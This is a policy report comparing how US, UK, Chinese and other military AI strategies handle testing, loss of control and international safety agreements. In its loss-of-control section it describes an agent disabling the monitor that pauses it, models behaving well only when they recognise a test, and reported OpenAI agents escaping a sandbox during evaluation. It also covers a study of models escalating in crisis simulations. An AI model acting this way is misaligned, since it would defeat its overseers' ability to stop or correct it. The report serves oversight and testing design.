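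The House Armed Services Committee approved a version on 5 June that would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would leave most of the details to the department. Congress was still debating the defence bill's contents on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The Senate committee's rules were therefore not yet law, and it is unclear how many of them the final bill will contain.

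### Who is left to do the checking?

Both the directive and the Senate text rely on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently assesses whether weapons work before troops receive them. For autonomous weapons, the office sets standards for realistic tests, judges whether the systems it oversees have met them, and decides what further tests a software change needs.

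In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, which he expected to save $300 million a year. These figures come from Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which draws on an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog. The office had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

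| | Before the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 126 | 45 |
| Weapon programmes it oversees | 265 | 173 |
| Programmes per post | 2.1 | 3.8 |

The number of programmes fell by about a third and the number of posts by nearly two-thirds, so each remaining post covers almost twice as many programmes. The real increase is probably larger, because the office also lost its contractors. GAO found that some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Those decisions may have been right, but losing most of its staff gave the office a strong incentive to make them.

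The cuts also reduced the expertise needed to test autonomous weapons. The office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, although it built up new units for cyber and space. Staff told GAO that they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that drones must withstand.

The office sees even less of the programmes that move fastest. It oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on the Pentagon's "middle tier" route, which lets programmes skip many of the usual steps in buying a weapon, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 specifically to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. An autonomous weapon on this route must still pass the tests in Directive 3000.09, but the service that wants the weapon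 may be the only body checking that it does.

Hegseth defended the wider approach in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He has a point, because troops without drones are also in danger. But if testers miss a fault, troops may discover it in combat, and then the policy will have increased operational risk as well.

GAO warns of "undocumented shortfalls" in new weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). It did not confirm that the cuts had caused any faulty weapon to reach troops. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because the office that would document one lost its staff.

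Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. The U.S. Senate's *Final Letter on GAO review of DOTE* (2026), sent in August, complains that the office's annual reports have been removed from its website. By May the office had also missed a 60-day deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected testing.

The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which teaches the rest of the department about responsible AI, is short-staffed as well. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a separate GAO review, published in October, of ten AI projects. The division had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

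GAO asked an official from each project about the department's six principles for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, which may be a good sign because it shows that those teams looked for risks.

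Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The four officials did not necessarily break a rule, because the principles come from a 2021 memo and not a binding instruction. For autonomous weapons, however, the directive requires a monitoring plan before fielding. The Pentagon agreed to address the staff shortage but, according to NPR, had not done so by 22 October.

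More testing does not always slow fielding. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared Pentagon policy with the practices of leading companies that bring complex products to market quickly. Those companies test repeatedly during development, and GAO concluded that the Pentagon could buy weapons faster by doing more of this. The finding supports part of Britain's claim that responsible adoption is also quick adoption. But the Pentagon's plans for modern testing call for a highly skilled workforce, which is hard to reconcile with deep cuts to the staff who oversee testing.

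### How firm are Britain's rules?

Britain's nearest equivalent to Directive 3000.09 is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI. Like other Joint Service Publications, it separates directions that staff must follow from guidance on how to follow them. It covers the governance, development and assurance of AI throughout a system's life.

JSP 936 covers more than the American directive because it isn't limited to weapons. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the unarmed drone that labels vehicles, but a British team building it would have to follow JSP 936. The same should be true of software that recommends targets. The wider scope is an advantage because a wrong label can lead to deaths even when the drone carries no weapon.

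Britain is about as flexible as the United States on the role of humans. The standard in JSP 936 is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The ministry's 2022 policy uses the stronger-sounding phrase "meaningful human control", but lets people exercise that control through limits they set beforehand. A British commander could therefore probably send the same drone up the same valley for an hour.

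The British rules are harder to judge in practice. Responsible AI Senior Officers oversee compliance from inside the organisations they check. They will know the projects well, but may find it awkward to delay a drone that their own leaders want. America set up its test office to be independent of the services for much the same reason.

Britain's Ministry of Defence does not appear to have published how much of its budget for autonomous systems will pay for testing, how many people will do the testing, or how many projects have failed to meet JSP 936. The American cuts are better known than any British shortage partly because American auditors counted the posts. Britain's National Audit Office could count British testing posts too.

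### What can two incidents show about testing?

Early in this year's war, the United States struck a girls' school in Iran after human checks reportedly missed an algorithm's error. According to NOTUS, the United States had labelled the school as a military facility, reportedly because its data was outdated. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the war's first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That pace suggests that people had little time to question targets, although many can check targets at the same time, so each check could have taken longer than 86 seconds.

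These reports don't establish that Claude selected the school, or that AI was the main cause. People make the same mistake without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps.

Tests of the model alone might not have prevented the strike. A program that reads a target list perfectly will still return a school as a target if the list describes it as a barracks. Validation has a better chance, because testers could compare a sample of entries with recent satellite pictures and count the outdated ones. No public evidence shows whether anyone did this or skipped a test that the rules required. If the software only recommended targets, Directive 3000.09 probably didn't apply to it.

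The strike is fairly good evidence that human involvement doesn't guarantee a real check, but weak evidence about the quality of American testing.

The deaths of three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026 are harder still to interpret. Reports attribute them to a fully autonomous Russian drone, but outsiders usually struggle to prove that software rather than a distant operator chose a target. Even if the attribution is right, the drone may have mistaken the civilians for soldiers, its users may have sent it into a populated area without caring who was there, or they may have wanted to kill civilians. Better testing could have helped prevent a mistaken identification, but it would have done little about the users' intentions, because testing only checks whether a weapon does what its users want.

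Investigators could distinguish between these explanations if they had the drone's record of what its sensors detected and why it attacked. The Senate committee would require American systems to keep such records. Russia's public papers on autonomous weapons include no similar requirement.

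## Do the strategies treat loss of control as a danger?

Defence documents cover misfiring weapons in some detail, but contain much less about AI that its operators can't correct. Tests can show whether a weapon does what its users want in the conditions the testers thought of. They are less reliable for predicting whether a capable AI agent will pursue something its users don't want and work around their attempts to stop it.

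### Three things the phrase can mean

A stray weapon attacks the wrong target or keeps going after its operator has called it off. For example, a drone might mistake an ambulance for a lorry, or fly on after jamming has cut its link. A CNAS paper on autonomous weapons (2021) used "loss of control" in this sense, next to "unintended engagements".

Runaway escalation takes at least two systems, and it can happen even when all of them work correctly. If two navies each let software answer any attack after two seconds, with 20 per cent more force than the attacker used, the systems would fire thirty replies in a minute, and the last would be more than 200 times as large as the original attack. Real ships would run out of missiles long before that, but a commander who needed two minutes to read the first alert would still be too late to stop the exchange.

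Resistant AI is a capable system that acts against its operators and gets around their corrections. For example, an agent with orders to keep supplies moving might disable the monitoring program that keeps pausing it, only because the pauses delay the supplies. An agent with passwords, software tools and several days to work might be able to do this, but a system that only identifies tanks could not. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation escaped their restricted environment and broke into an outside platform.

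These kinds of loss of control call for largely different remedies. More trials in snow would help stop a weapon from going astray, but they wouldn't slow an exchange of fire between two navies. Extra trials could even make an AI system that resists human control look safer than it is, if it behaves well whenever it recognises a trial.

### How bad, and how hard to stop?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control for their *Loss of Control Playbook* and found no agreement among them. In American defence documents alone, the phrase can refer to an enemy taking over a weapon, stolen information or near misses in air combat. An officer and an AI researcher could therefore agree that loss of control is unacceptable while thinking of different events.

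Definitions of loss of control written for AI differ too. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, covers AI outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also covers a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators. If a drone leaves its assigned valley and its operator then brings it home, that is loss of control under the Senate bill but not under the Singapore Consensus.

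To sort such cases, Stix and colleagues plotted twelve scenarios by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). They ended up with three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, and falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain.
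- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

These degrees describe the damage, whatever its cause. A stray drone would normally be a deviation, while runaway escalation between nuclear powers could be far worse. AI that resists control could fall anywhere on the scale. The July break-in was presumably near the bottom.

The scale helps distinguish an embarrassing incident from a national emergency, but it suits war badly because the researchers used economic impact as a stand-in for severity and persistence. A strike on a school full of children would have very little economic impact. The researchers also concede that the scale's boundaries are inexact.

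### What the documents contain

Two texts that say more than most about advanced AI are a law and an essay rather than strategies. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) is part of the annual defence act. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") (2026) appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal.

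In the table, "named" means that the strategy describes the danger of losing control. "Other name" means that it discusses something else, such as reliability, in words that would also cover loss of control.

| Text | Authority | Stray weapon | Runaway escalation | Resistant AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) | Binds the department | Named: "unintended engagements" | Other name: limits on each weapon's time and area | Other name: operators can switch functions off |
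| Department of War, January 2026 | Orders to the department | None apparent | None apparent | Probably named, as a risk to accept: "imperfect alignment" |
| White House, NSPM-11 | Orders to the executive branch | Other name: "reliable, robust" | None in the public text | Other name: "steerable, and controllable" |
| US Congress, section 1535 | Statute | None | Other name: "oversight of mission command" | Other name: humans' ability to "override artificial intelligence" |
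| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 strategy | Ministry policy | Named: some capabilities "will simply malfunction" | Named: "machine-speed escalation" | Other name: "extreme and even existential risks" |
| China's State Council Information Office, 2025 | Government policy, but no orders to the army | Named: "unauthorized actions" | None in the part on military AI | Other name: weapons "under human control" |
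| Qing Yuan, in *Qiushi* | Party journal; binds nobody | Named: "algorithmic misjudgement" | Named: command systems "compress decision cycles" | Named: "signs of escaping human constraints" |

The best-known principles of the other states and NATO apply most easily to weapons that behave in unintended ways. NATO's governability principle and Russia's list of controls both include a way to switch a system off. Japan cancels lethal weapons that work "completely without human involvement", India's research chief wants to prevent "mission failures and unintended consequences", and France insists on sufficient human control and a responsible commander. An off switch would also help against AI that resists control, as long as the AI can't interfere with the switch.

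Qing Yuan's wording is the plainest but has the least authority over any army. The American texts, which officials must obey, mostly use general engineering terms to cover AI that resists control. A determined official could build strict rules on those terms, but one who has never thought about an agent disabling its own monitor could follow them faithfully without testing for it.

### What would show that a model is controllable?

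NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its "operation and outcomes" and correct it when necessary. It defines steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives.

Steerability and controllability are different safeguards. A system is steerable if its operators can give it the aims they want, and controllable if they can catch and correct it even when its aims are wrong. A badly trained model on an isolated laptop may be controllable but not steerable. A swarm of well-trained drones may be steerable but move too fast for anyone to control.

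The definition of controllability sets no time limit for monitoring or correction. Officers who find an air-defence system's mistake in the log the next morning and correct the software have monitored the outcome and taken corrective action. A system could therefore meet the definition and still allow runaway escalation.

Steerability raises the question of who sets the objectives. After the dispute with Anthropic, officials could take "steerable" to mean that a model does what the department asks, without its maker's restrictions. Such a model would be more obedient, but a spy who stole it could also steer it.

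The memorandum's other protections are aimed at other risks. The rule against outsiders disabling or degrading military AI covers companies and adversaries, but doesn't mention a system that disables its own safeguards. The White House's definition of incident response includes "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal doesn't quite fit either category, though officials could read the definition broadly enough to include it.

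A test of controllability could start by checking whether an agent obeys orders to stop. Suppose testers give a planning agent a two-day task, order it to stop halfway through, and repeat this 300 times. If the agent tended to ignore 1 per cent of such orders, the chance of it obeying all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Obeying all 300 would therefore be fairly good evidence that it ignores fewer than 1 per cent of stop orders.

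A failure rate just under 1 per cent may still be too high. If an army runs 1,000 agents and sends each of them one stop order a day, nearly ten would keep running every day at that rate. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 test runs without a failure.

The test runs also have to be difficult. An agent that stops when nothing is at stake may not stop when it is five minutes from finishing a task, so testers should try both. They should also test it when it has access to its own monitor and when jamming delays the order to stop. They should disguise some trials as ordinary work, in case the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A new version of the model would need much of this testing again, which would be hard to reconcile with Pete Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models.

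Steerability is harder to test because it concerns what goes on inside the model. One team could secretly train an unwanted aim into a copy of the model, such as favouring one supplier's missiles, and a second team could try to find it and train it out. If the second team fails, there is little reason to trust it when it reports no unwanted aims in the real model, but even success would show only that it can find and remove the kind of aim that people think to plant.

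Neither test could prove that a frontier model (one of the most advanced) will stay under control, but both could rule out some that won't. The tests would fit naturally into the standard testing methods that President Trump ordered in June.

Stix and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to control where an army deploys the system, what tools and opportunities it has there, and what it has permission to do. They focus on these conditions because researchers understand models' capabilities and tendencies poorly. An inspector can also check a list of permissions much more easily than a model's aims. The planning agent, for example, might be able to read supply data and draft orders but not send them.

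Limiting an agent's access makes it less useful, since an agent that can't send orders saves less time. Hegseth's January orders on data sharing and battle-management agents both give agents more access instead. The researchers also warn that a very advanced system might talk its users into granting extra permissions.

### Britain's "existential risks"

The UK Ministry of Defence promised in 2022 to keep a broad view of AI's dangers, "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise". The phrase appears in both the strategy's summary and its chapter on international policy, so it was probably deliberate.

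The ministry doesn't explain which risks it means. On the next page it writes that "AI is not itself a threat", because AI is an enabling technology. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, similarly wrote in the foreword that AI-enabled systems pose a threat "in the hands of our adversaries". Together, these passages suggest that the ministry expected the worst dangers to come from hostile people or unstable relations between states. They don't exclude AI that resists human control, but they give officials little reason to look for it.

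The strategy is much more definite about escalation. The ministry warns that less human involvement in operations, or even less human control over them, could "create spirals of violence". It wants to learn from finance and other fields that have rules to limit sudden shocks, but it doesn't propose similar rules for weapons.

The ministry commits itself mostly to study, including wargames and red-teaming (exercises in which staff play the enemy). It names no official responsible for existential risks and sets no deadline or level of danger at which the armed forces would have to stop. It makes a firmer promise to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons "at all times", whatever AI it uses in strategic systems.

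### A committee for AI that doesn't exist yet

The American text with the most legal weight is section 1535, which became law in December 2025. In it, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must write policy for AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including AI that approaches or reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

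Senator Mike Rounds had proposed a similar body, the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, in a July 2025 bill before the US Senate (2025). The final name is vaguer, but the committee's duties still include AGI. The committee must forecast which technologies might lead to AGI, assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing it and plan defences against their use of it.

The clause closest to addressing AI that resists human control requires the committee to assess how AI would affect commanders' oversight of missions, and "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or other controls. The committee must also set out guardrails to keep "appropriate human decision making", but only "to the extent practical". An override is least practical when an AI system is fast and well connected, which is also when people most need one, so this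 qualification could excuse leaving it out in those cases.

The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. The members Congress lists include the armed services' second-ranking officers and the officials in charge of buying, research, intelligence and AI. These officials are senior enough to change policy. But the list leaves out the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office independently checks whether weapons work, and the under secretary for policy, who helps approve autonomous weapons. The secretary may add others.

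The committee has an unusually secure basis in statute, which Hegseth's waiver board can't set aside, but it doesn't stop the department from fielding anything. Congress requires quarterly meetings and a report by 31 January 2027, with a public version of the unclassified part, and the committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027. The department doesn't appear to have announced a meeting by early December. If the report specifies what an override must do and how to test one, it would fill the largest gap in the American documents.

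### The warning in *Qiushi*

Qing Yuan covers all three dangers in one paragraph. According to the paragraph, armed forces are deploying autonomous platforms faster, command systems are shortening the time for decisions, and an algorithm's misjudgement could easily escalate a conflict. "Even more alarming" (in translation) is that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations during an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid improvement, and might even threaten human survival.

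*Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026), notes that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The sentence about human survival doesn't depend on which translation is used.

The essay matters because of where it appeared. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers its warning about existential risk stronger than any earlier one in a publication of that standing. *Qiushi*'s website then published a shorter version on 27 November that kept the warning, so the editors evidently accepted it. But an essay in a Party journal isn't an order from the Central Military Commission, and this one contains no test that the Chinese army must pass. Qing Yuan doesn't call for slower development. The recommendations include monitoring, early warning, emergency response and keeping AI under human control at all times,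 as well as giving industry room to experiment.

A July commentary on the same website, Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), was more partisan. Zhong used the OpenAI break-in as evidence that America's market-led approach neglects safety. Zhong also presented both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely and Yann LeCun's objection that people who fear a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

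The November essay describes the danger as one that no single country could manage. The change from the earlier text may reflect a real shift in opinion, or only the difference between a quick response to American news and an essay about global governance. Neither text shows whether the Chinese army has changed how it tests AI agents.

### Won't armed forces insist on obedience?

Armies are better prepared for loss of control than most organisations because they train people to follow orders, record who gave them and punish those who disobey. Generals do not want a weapon that follows its own plans instead of orders. China's State Council Information Office gives "unauthorized actions" as the reason for human control, and the White House praises an "unbroken chain of command". Self-interest alone should make commanders reject an agent they have seen ignore a stop order.

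This is a good reason to expect armed forces to want control, and it probably works well for faults that show up early. It is a weaker reason to expect them to get it. The threat of a court martial deters soldiers, but there is no reason to think it would change what a model does. Commanders may also miss disobedience, particularly if the agent does most of its work correctly and quickly.

A military needs staff as well as will to insist on control of its AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI is short of people. Hegseth's willingness to accept "imperfect alignment" also suggests that a military in a hurry may settle for less obedience from AI than its traditions would imply.

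Obedience does nothing about runaway escalation. The software of the two navies followed its orders exactly, and the orders were the problem.

Stix and colleagues think a threat of losing control of AI is very likely to arise eventually. They argue that competition gives AI systems more access and permissions until a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction could do great harm. They give no date or probability, and their argument depends on nobody taking back enough of those permissions. An army that insisted on control could be an exception, but it would have to remove useful permissions from agents that hadn't yet done anything wrong while a rival was granting more.

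### Is this the developers' problem?

There is a sensible case for leaving resistant AI to the companies that make the models, because they control the training and can study a model before any soldier uses it. The July break-in happened during a company's own evaluation. Some civilian rules also cover loss of control much more directly than defence documents do. California's SB 53 includes it among the safety incidents that developers must identify and report, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats it as a systemic risk.

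Armed forces that buy AI models would benefit if the companies solved the loss-of-control problem, but the American government is reluctant to force them to. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president argued in September for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the Pentagon relies on the developers and the White House on their cooperation, there may be nobody with a firm duty to check their work.

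A developer also can't test a model for every use that an army will find. The developer may know how the model behaves when it edits code, but not how it behaves once an army has decided to let it move ammunition, see classified intelligence and recommend targets under jamming. NSPM-11 lets agencies customise commercial models or build their own, which makes those agencies developers too.

Because the memorandum bans supplier kill switches, a company that discovers its model hides actions from monitors can't shut down the military copies itself. It has to persuade an official to do it, and that official needs to know how to stop the model and which missions will fail when it stops.

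## What room do the strategies leave for safety agreements?

A ministry can test its own AI agents and limit their permissions, but it can't by itself prevent two navies' automatic systems from escalating a clash. For that it needs a safety agreement with the other state, meaning a commitment, binding or not, that lowers the risk of accidents, escalation or loss of control from AI. Even hostile governments have a reason to want one, since in the race model both sides would be better off if both were more careful.

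Governments have discussed safety agreements, and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin find in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that international efforts grew in "breadth and depth" during 2025. But the most powerful states have become less willing to sign agreements.

### What have states accepted and refused?

| Date | Text or vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, first summit on responsible military AI, The Hague | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
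| November 2023 | US-led Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy | 58 states by late 2024, but not China, Russia or India |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, second summit, Seoul | 61 states, but not China |
| November 2024 | US–China statement on nuclear weapons | Both presidents |
| December 2024 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | 166 for, 3 against, 15 abstentions |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI and nuclear command systems | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstentions |
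| December 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | 167 for, 5 against |
| February 2026 | Third summit, A Coruña | 35 of the 85 states present, but not the United States or China |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Six countries and ten companies, but not the United States or China |
| November 2026 | UN review conference on conventional weapons | Consensus to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |

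States that endorse the Political Declaration, including Britain, France and Japan, promise to test military AI rigorously for its intended uses and to keep the ability to switch off a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. The promise isn't legally binding, and nobody inspects the states that make it.

At the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a prisoner's dilemma. They want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

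The United States voted for a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against a similar one in 2025, joining Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* quotes the American objection that the resolution could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over American soldiers. The resolution itself authorised three days of discussion, which Klare (2026) reports took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. President Trump had signed NSPM-11 earlier that month.

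The United States also objected in February 2026 when the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve a 40-member scientific panel on AI, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel covers only civilian AI.

For autonomous weapons, the main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that thought an expert group's draft was enough to start negotiating from, and in September 2026 more than 70 states thought so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That same month, nearly 130 countries agreed on a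 text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

The treaty's review conference met from 16 to 21 November. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 states backed binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 supporters, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). That figure must include some states outside the treaty, which has only 128 parties.

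The proposal shrank during the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the successive versions:

- Early in the week, a clear majority wanted to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Friday afternoon, the text was about a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
- Overnight, this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
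- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m., they were only to "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

According to Løvold, Russia objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of a closed meeting relies partly on corridor talk. But Farge also reports that Russian opposition weakened the outcome. There is less evidence about the American role on the last night. *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on the opening day that both countries looked set to oppose negotiations on binding rules. Diplomats made concessions to win over both, but Løvold mentions only Russia as rejecting the final words.

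The Paris Call of 9 November avoids the veto by including only those willing to sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), its signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits.

### Can states keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions?

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement doesn't cover the satellites, radars and software that inform that decision by warning a president of incoming missiles. In the February 2023 draft of its Political Declaration, the United States had asked for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, but it dropped the passage before November that year. The Seoul blueprint contained much the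 same wording, and China didn't endorse it, though it may have had reasons other than the wording.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a real nuclear attack in any year, and an AI warning system raises one false alarm every ten years. Only about one alarm in a hundred would then be real. A president who knew this would probably wait, but one with ten minutes to decide and a screen reporting an attack with high confidence might launch. That launch would still be a human decision.

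Experiments with language models also suggest caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which five models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is a better reason to test models than a guide to how current ones behave.

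Little in the strategies would obstruct the narrow promise. Britain has promised political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", and China's State Council Information Office describes a highly centralised nuclear command. Leaders generally want to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves.

American rules, however, have become less explicit. The Biden framework of 2024 barred agencies from removing humans from steps critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 cancelled the memorandum behind the framework "and associated guidance", and its public text does not replace that rule. A policy statement in the annual defence act for 2025 still supports human action in carrying out the president's nuclear orders, and the Senate committee's version of the 2027 act would bar AI from launch decisions.

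The vote of December 2025 is harder to explain. The General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. The United Nations lists nine states as voting against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France, but not China. Britain, France and the United States can't have objected only to the resolution's broad scope, because in 2022 they had jointly promised human control over everything critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. They may have disliked its reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or other states making demands about their arsenals.

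No government will let a rival inspect its launch software. The five recognised nuclear powers could instead exchange descriptions of which launch steps require a person. They have already produced two editions of a joint glossary of nuclear terms, and a later edition could define "human control". States would also have largely their own reasons to keep a promise of human control, because automating the launch decision would save only a few minutes and risk starting a nuclear war by accident. A state would be most tempted to cheat if it feared that a first strike might kill its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that case, though by most accounts it leaves the final step to duty officers.

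### Would rivals tell each other about AI accidents?

Jamming could cause an autonomous patrol boat to lose track of its position, enter another country's waters and ram a coastguard ship. If the boat's owner reports a software fault within an hour, the other government may decide not to retaliate.

China already notifies other countries of some missile launches. The State Council Information Office cites an agreement with Russia on notifying each other of missile and rocket launches, and a warning that China gave other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Mokry expects Beijing to keep offering limited transparency of this kind while keeping its capabilities secret. In the United States, the incident repository that the Senate committee proposes would give officials an organised record to draw on.

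But the information office also insists that nuclear transparency be voluntary, and says openness about "intentions and policies" is the most useful kind. A rival reading an accident report would learn which conditions make the boat fail, rather than the other country's intentions or policies. The office also calls it "hypocritical" to create crises while calling for measures to reduce nuclear risks, and Chinese negotiators could easily say the same about AI. In NSPM-11, the White House orders a strategy for sharing intelligence about foreign AI with allies and partners, but doesn't provide for telling rivals about American failures.

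If the agreement covered only accidents that affect the other side, each side could check the other's notices against its own radar records. Neither side could see a failure inside the other's headquarters, so neither could enforce a duty to report one.

A government that rammed the ship on purpose could also blame the software. To make reports of a fault more believable, the two sides could agree that whoever reports one must keep every boat with the same software in port for 24 hours. That would cause little disruption after a real accident but would seriously disrupt a planned attack that was already under way.

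### Could they share test methods?

Armies can share test methods much more easily than test results. Suppose two armies agree to test every planning agent by ordering it to stop 300 times, sometimes under jamming. Neither army learns anything about the other's agents by agreeing to this. But if they exchanged the images on which their tank classifiers fail, each would learn what kind of camouflage netting hides tanks from the other's classifier.

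Several documents would allow countries to share methods for testing AI. President Trump ordered standard testing methods in June and allowed publication "where appropriate". NATO wants shared testing among its members, and Japan already recommends a Pentagon toolkit. Chinese military authors have also asked for standard datasets. There is also a precedent from the 1960s, when American officials spoke publicly about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt them.

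Finding a forum is harder. China wants rules made at the UN, and its information office rejects "discriminatory and exclusive rules, standards, and codes of conduct" from groups of countries, so it is unlikely to adopt a NATO method. But the United States said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" when it explained its vote against the 2025 resolution on military AI. International standards bodies may be the best compromise, since American and Chinese engineers already work on civilian AI standards there.

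States could check quite easily whether a method had been published, but not whether a rival had used it. They would also have to trust any results the rival reported, which is a good reason to begin with methods.

### Could they limit capability or deployment?

Every government in this comparison accepts some limit on its own weapons, at least on paper. Russia's list of controls includes limits on a weapon's targets and on its area and time of operation, and the Pentagon's directive has a similar rule on area and time. Diplomats could combine these into a joint rule that no weapon may choose its own targets outside an area and period that a commander has set.

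Russia opposes making limits on military AI binding, and India's new policy endorses lethal autonomous weapons. American officials would have to reconcile any limit with orders to remove barriers and deploy AI faster.

Verification is the biggest practical obstacle to safety agreements. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Researchers have no comparable measurement that would show whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Methods for reading a neural network's inner workings don't yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

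Software can also change after the inspector leaves. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and crashes into it, may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that AI carries out. An inspector therefore can't learn how an army will use these weapons by counting them.

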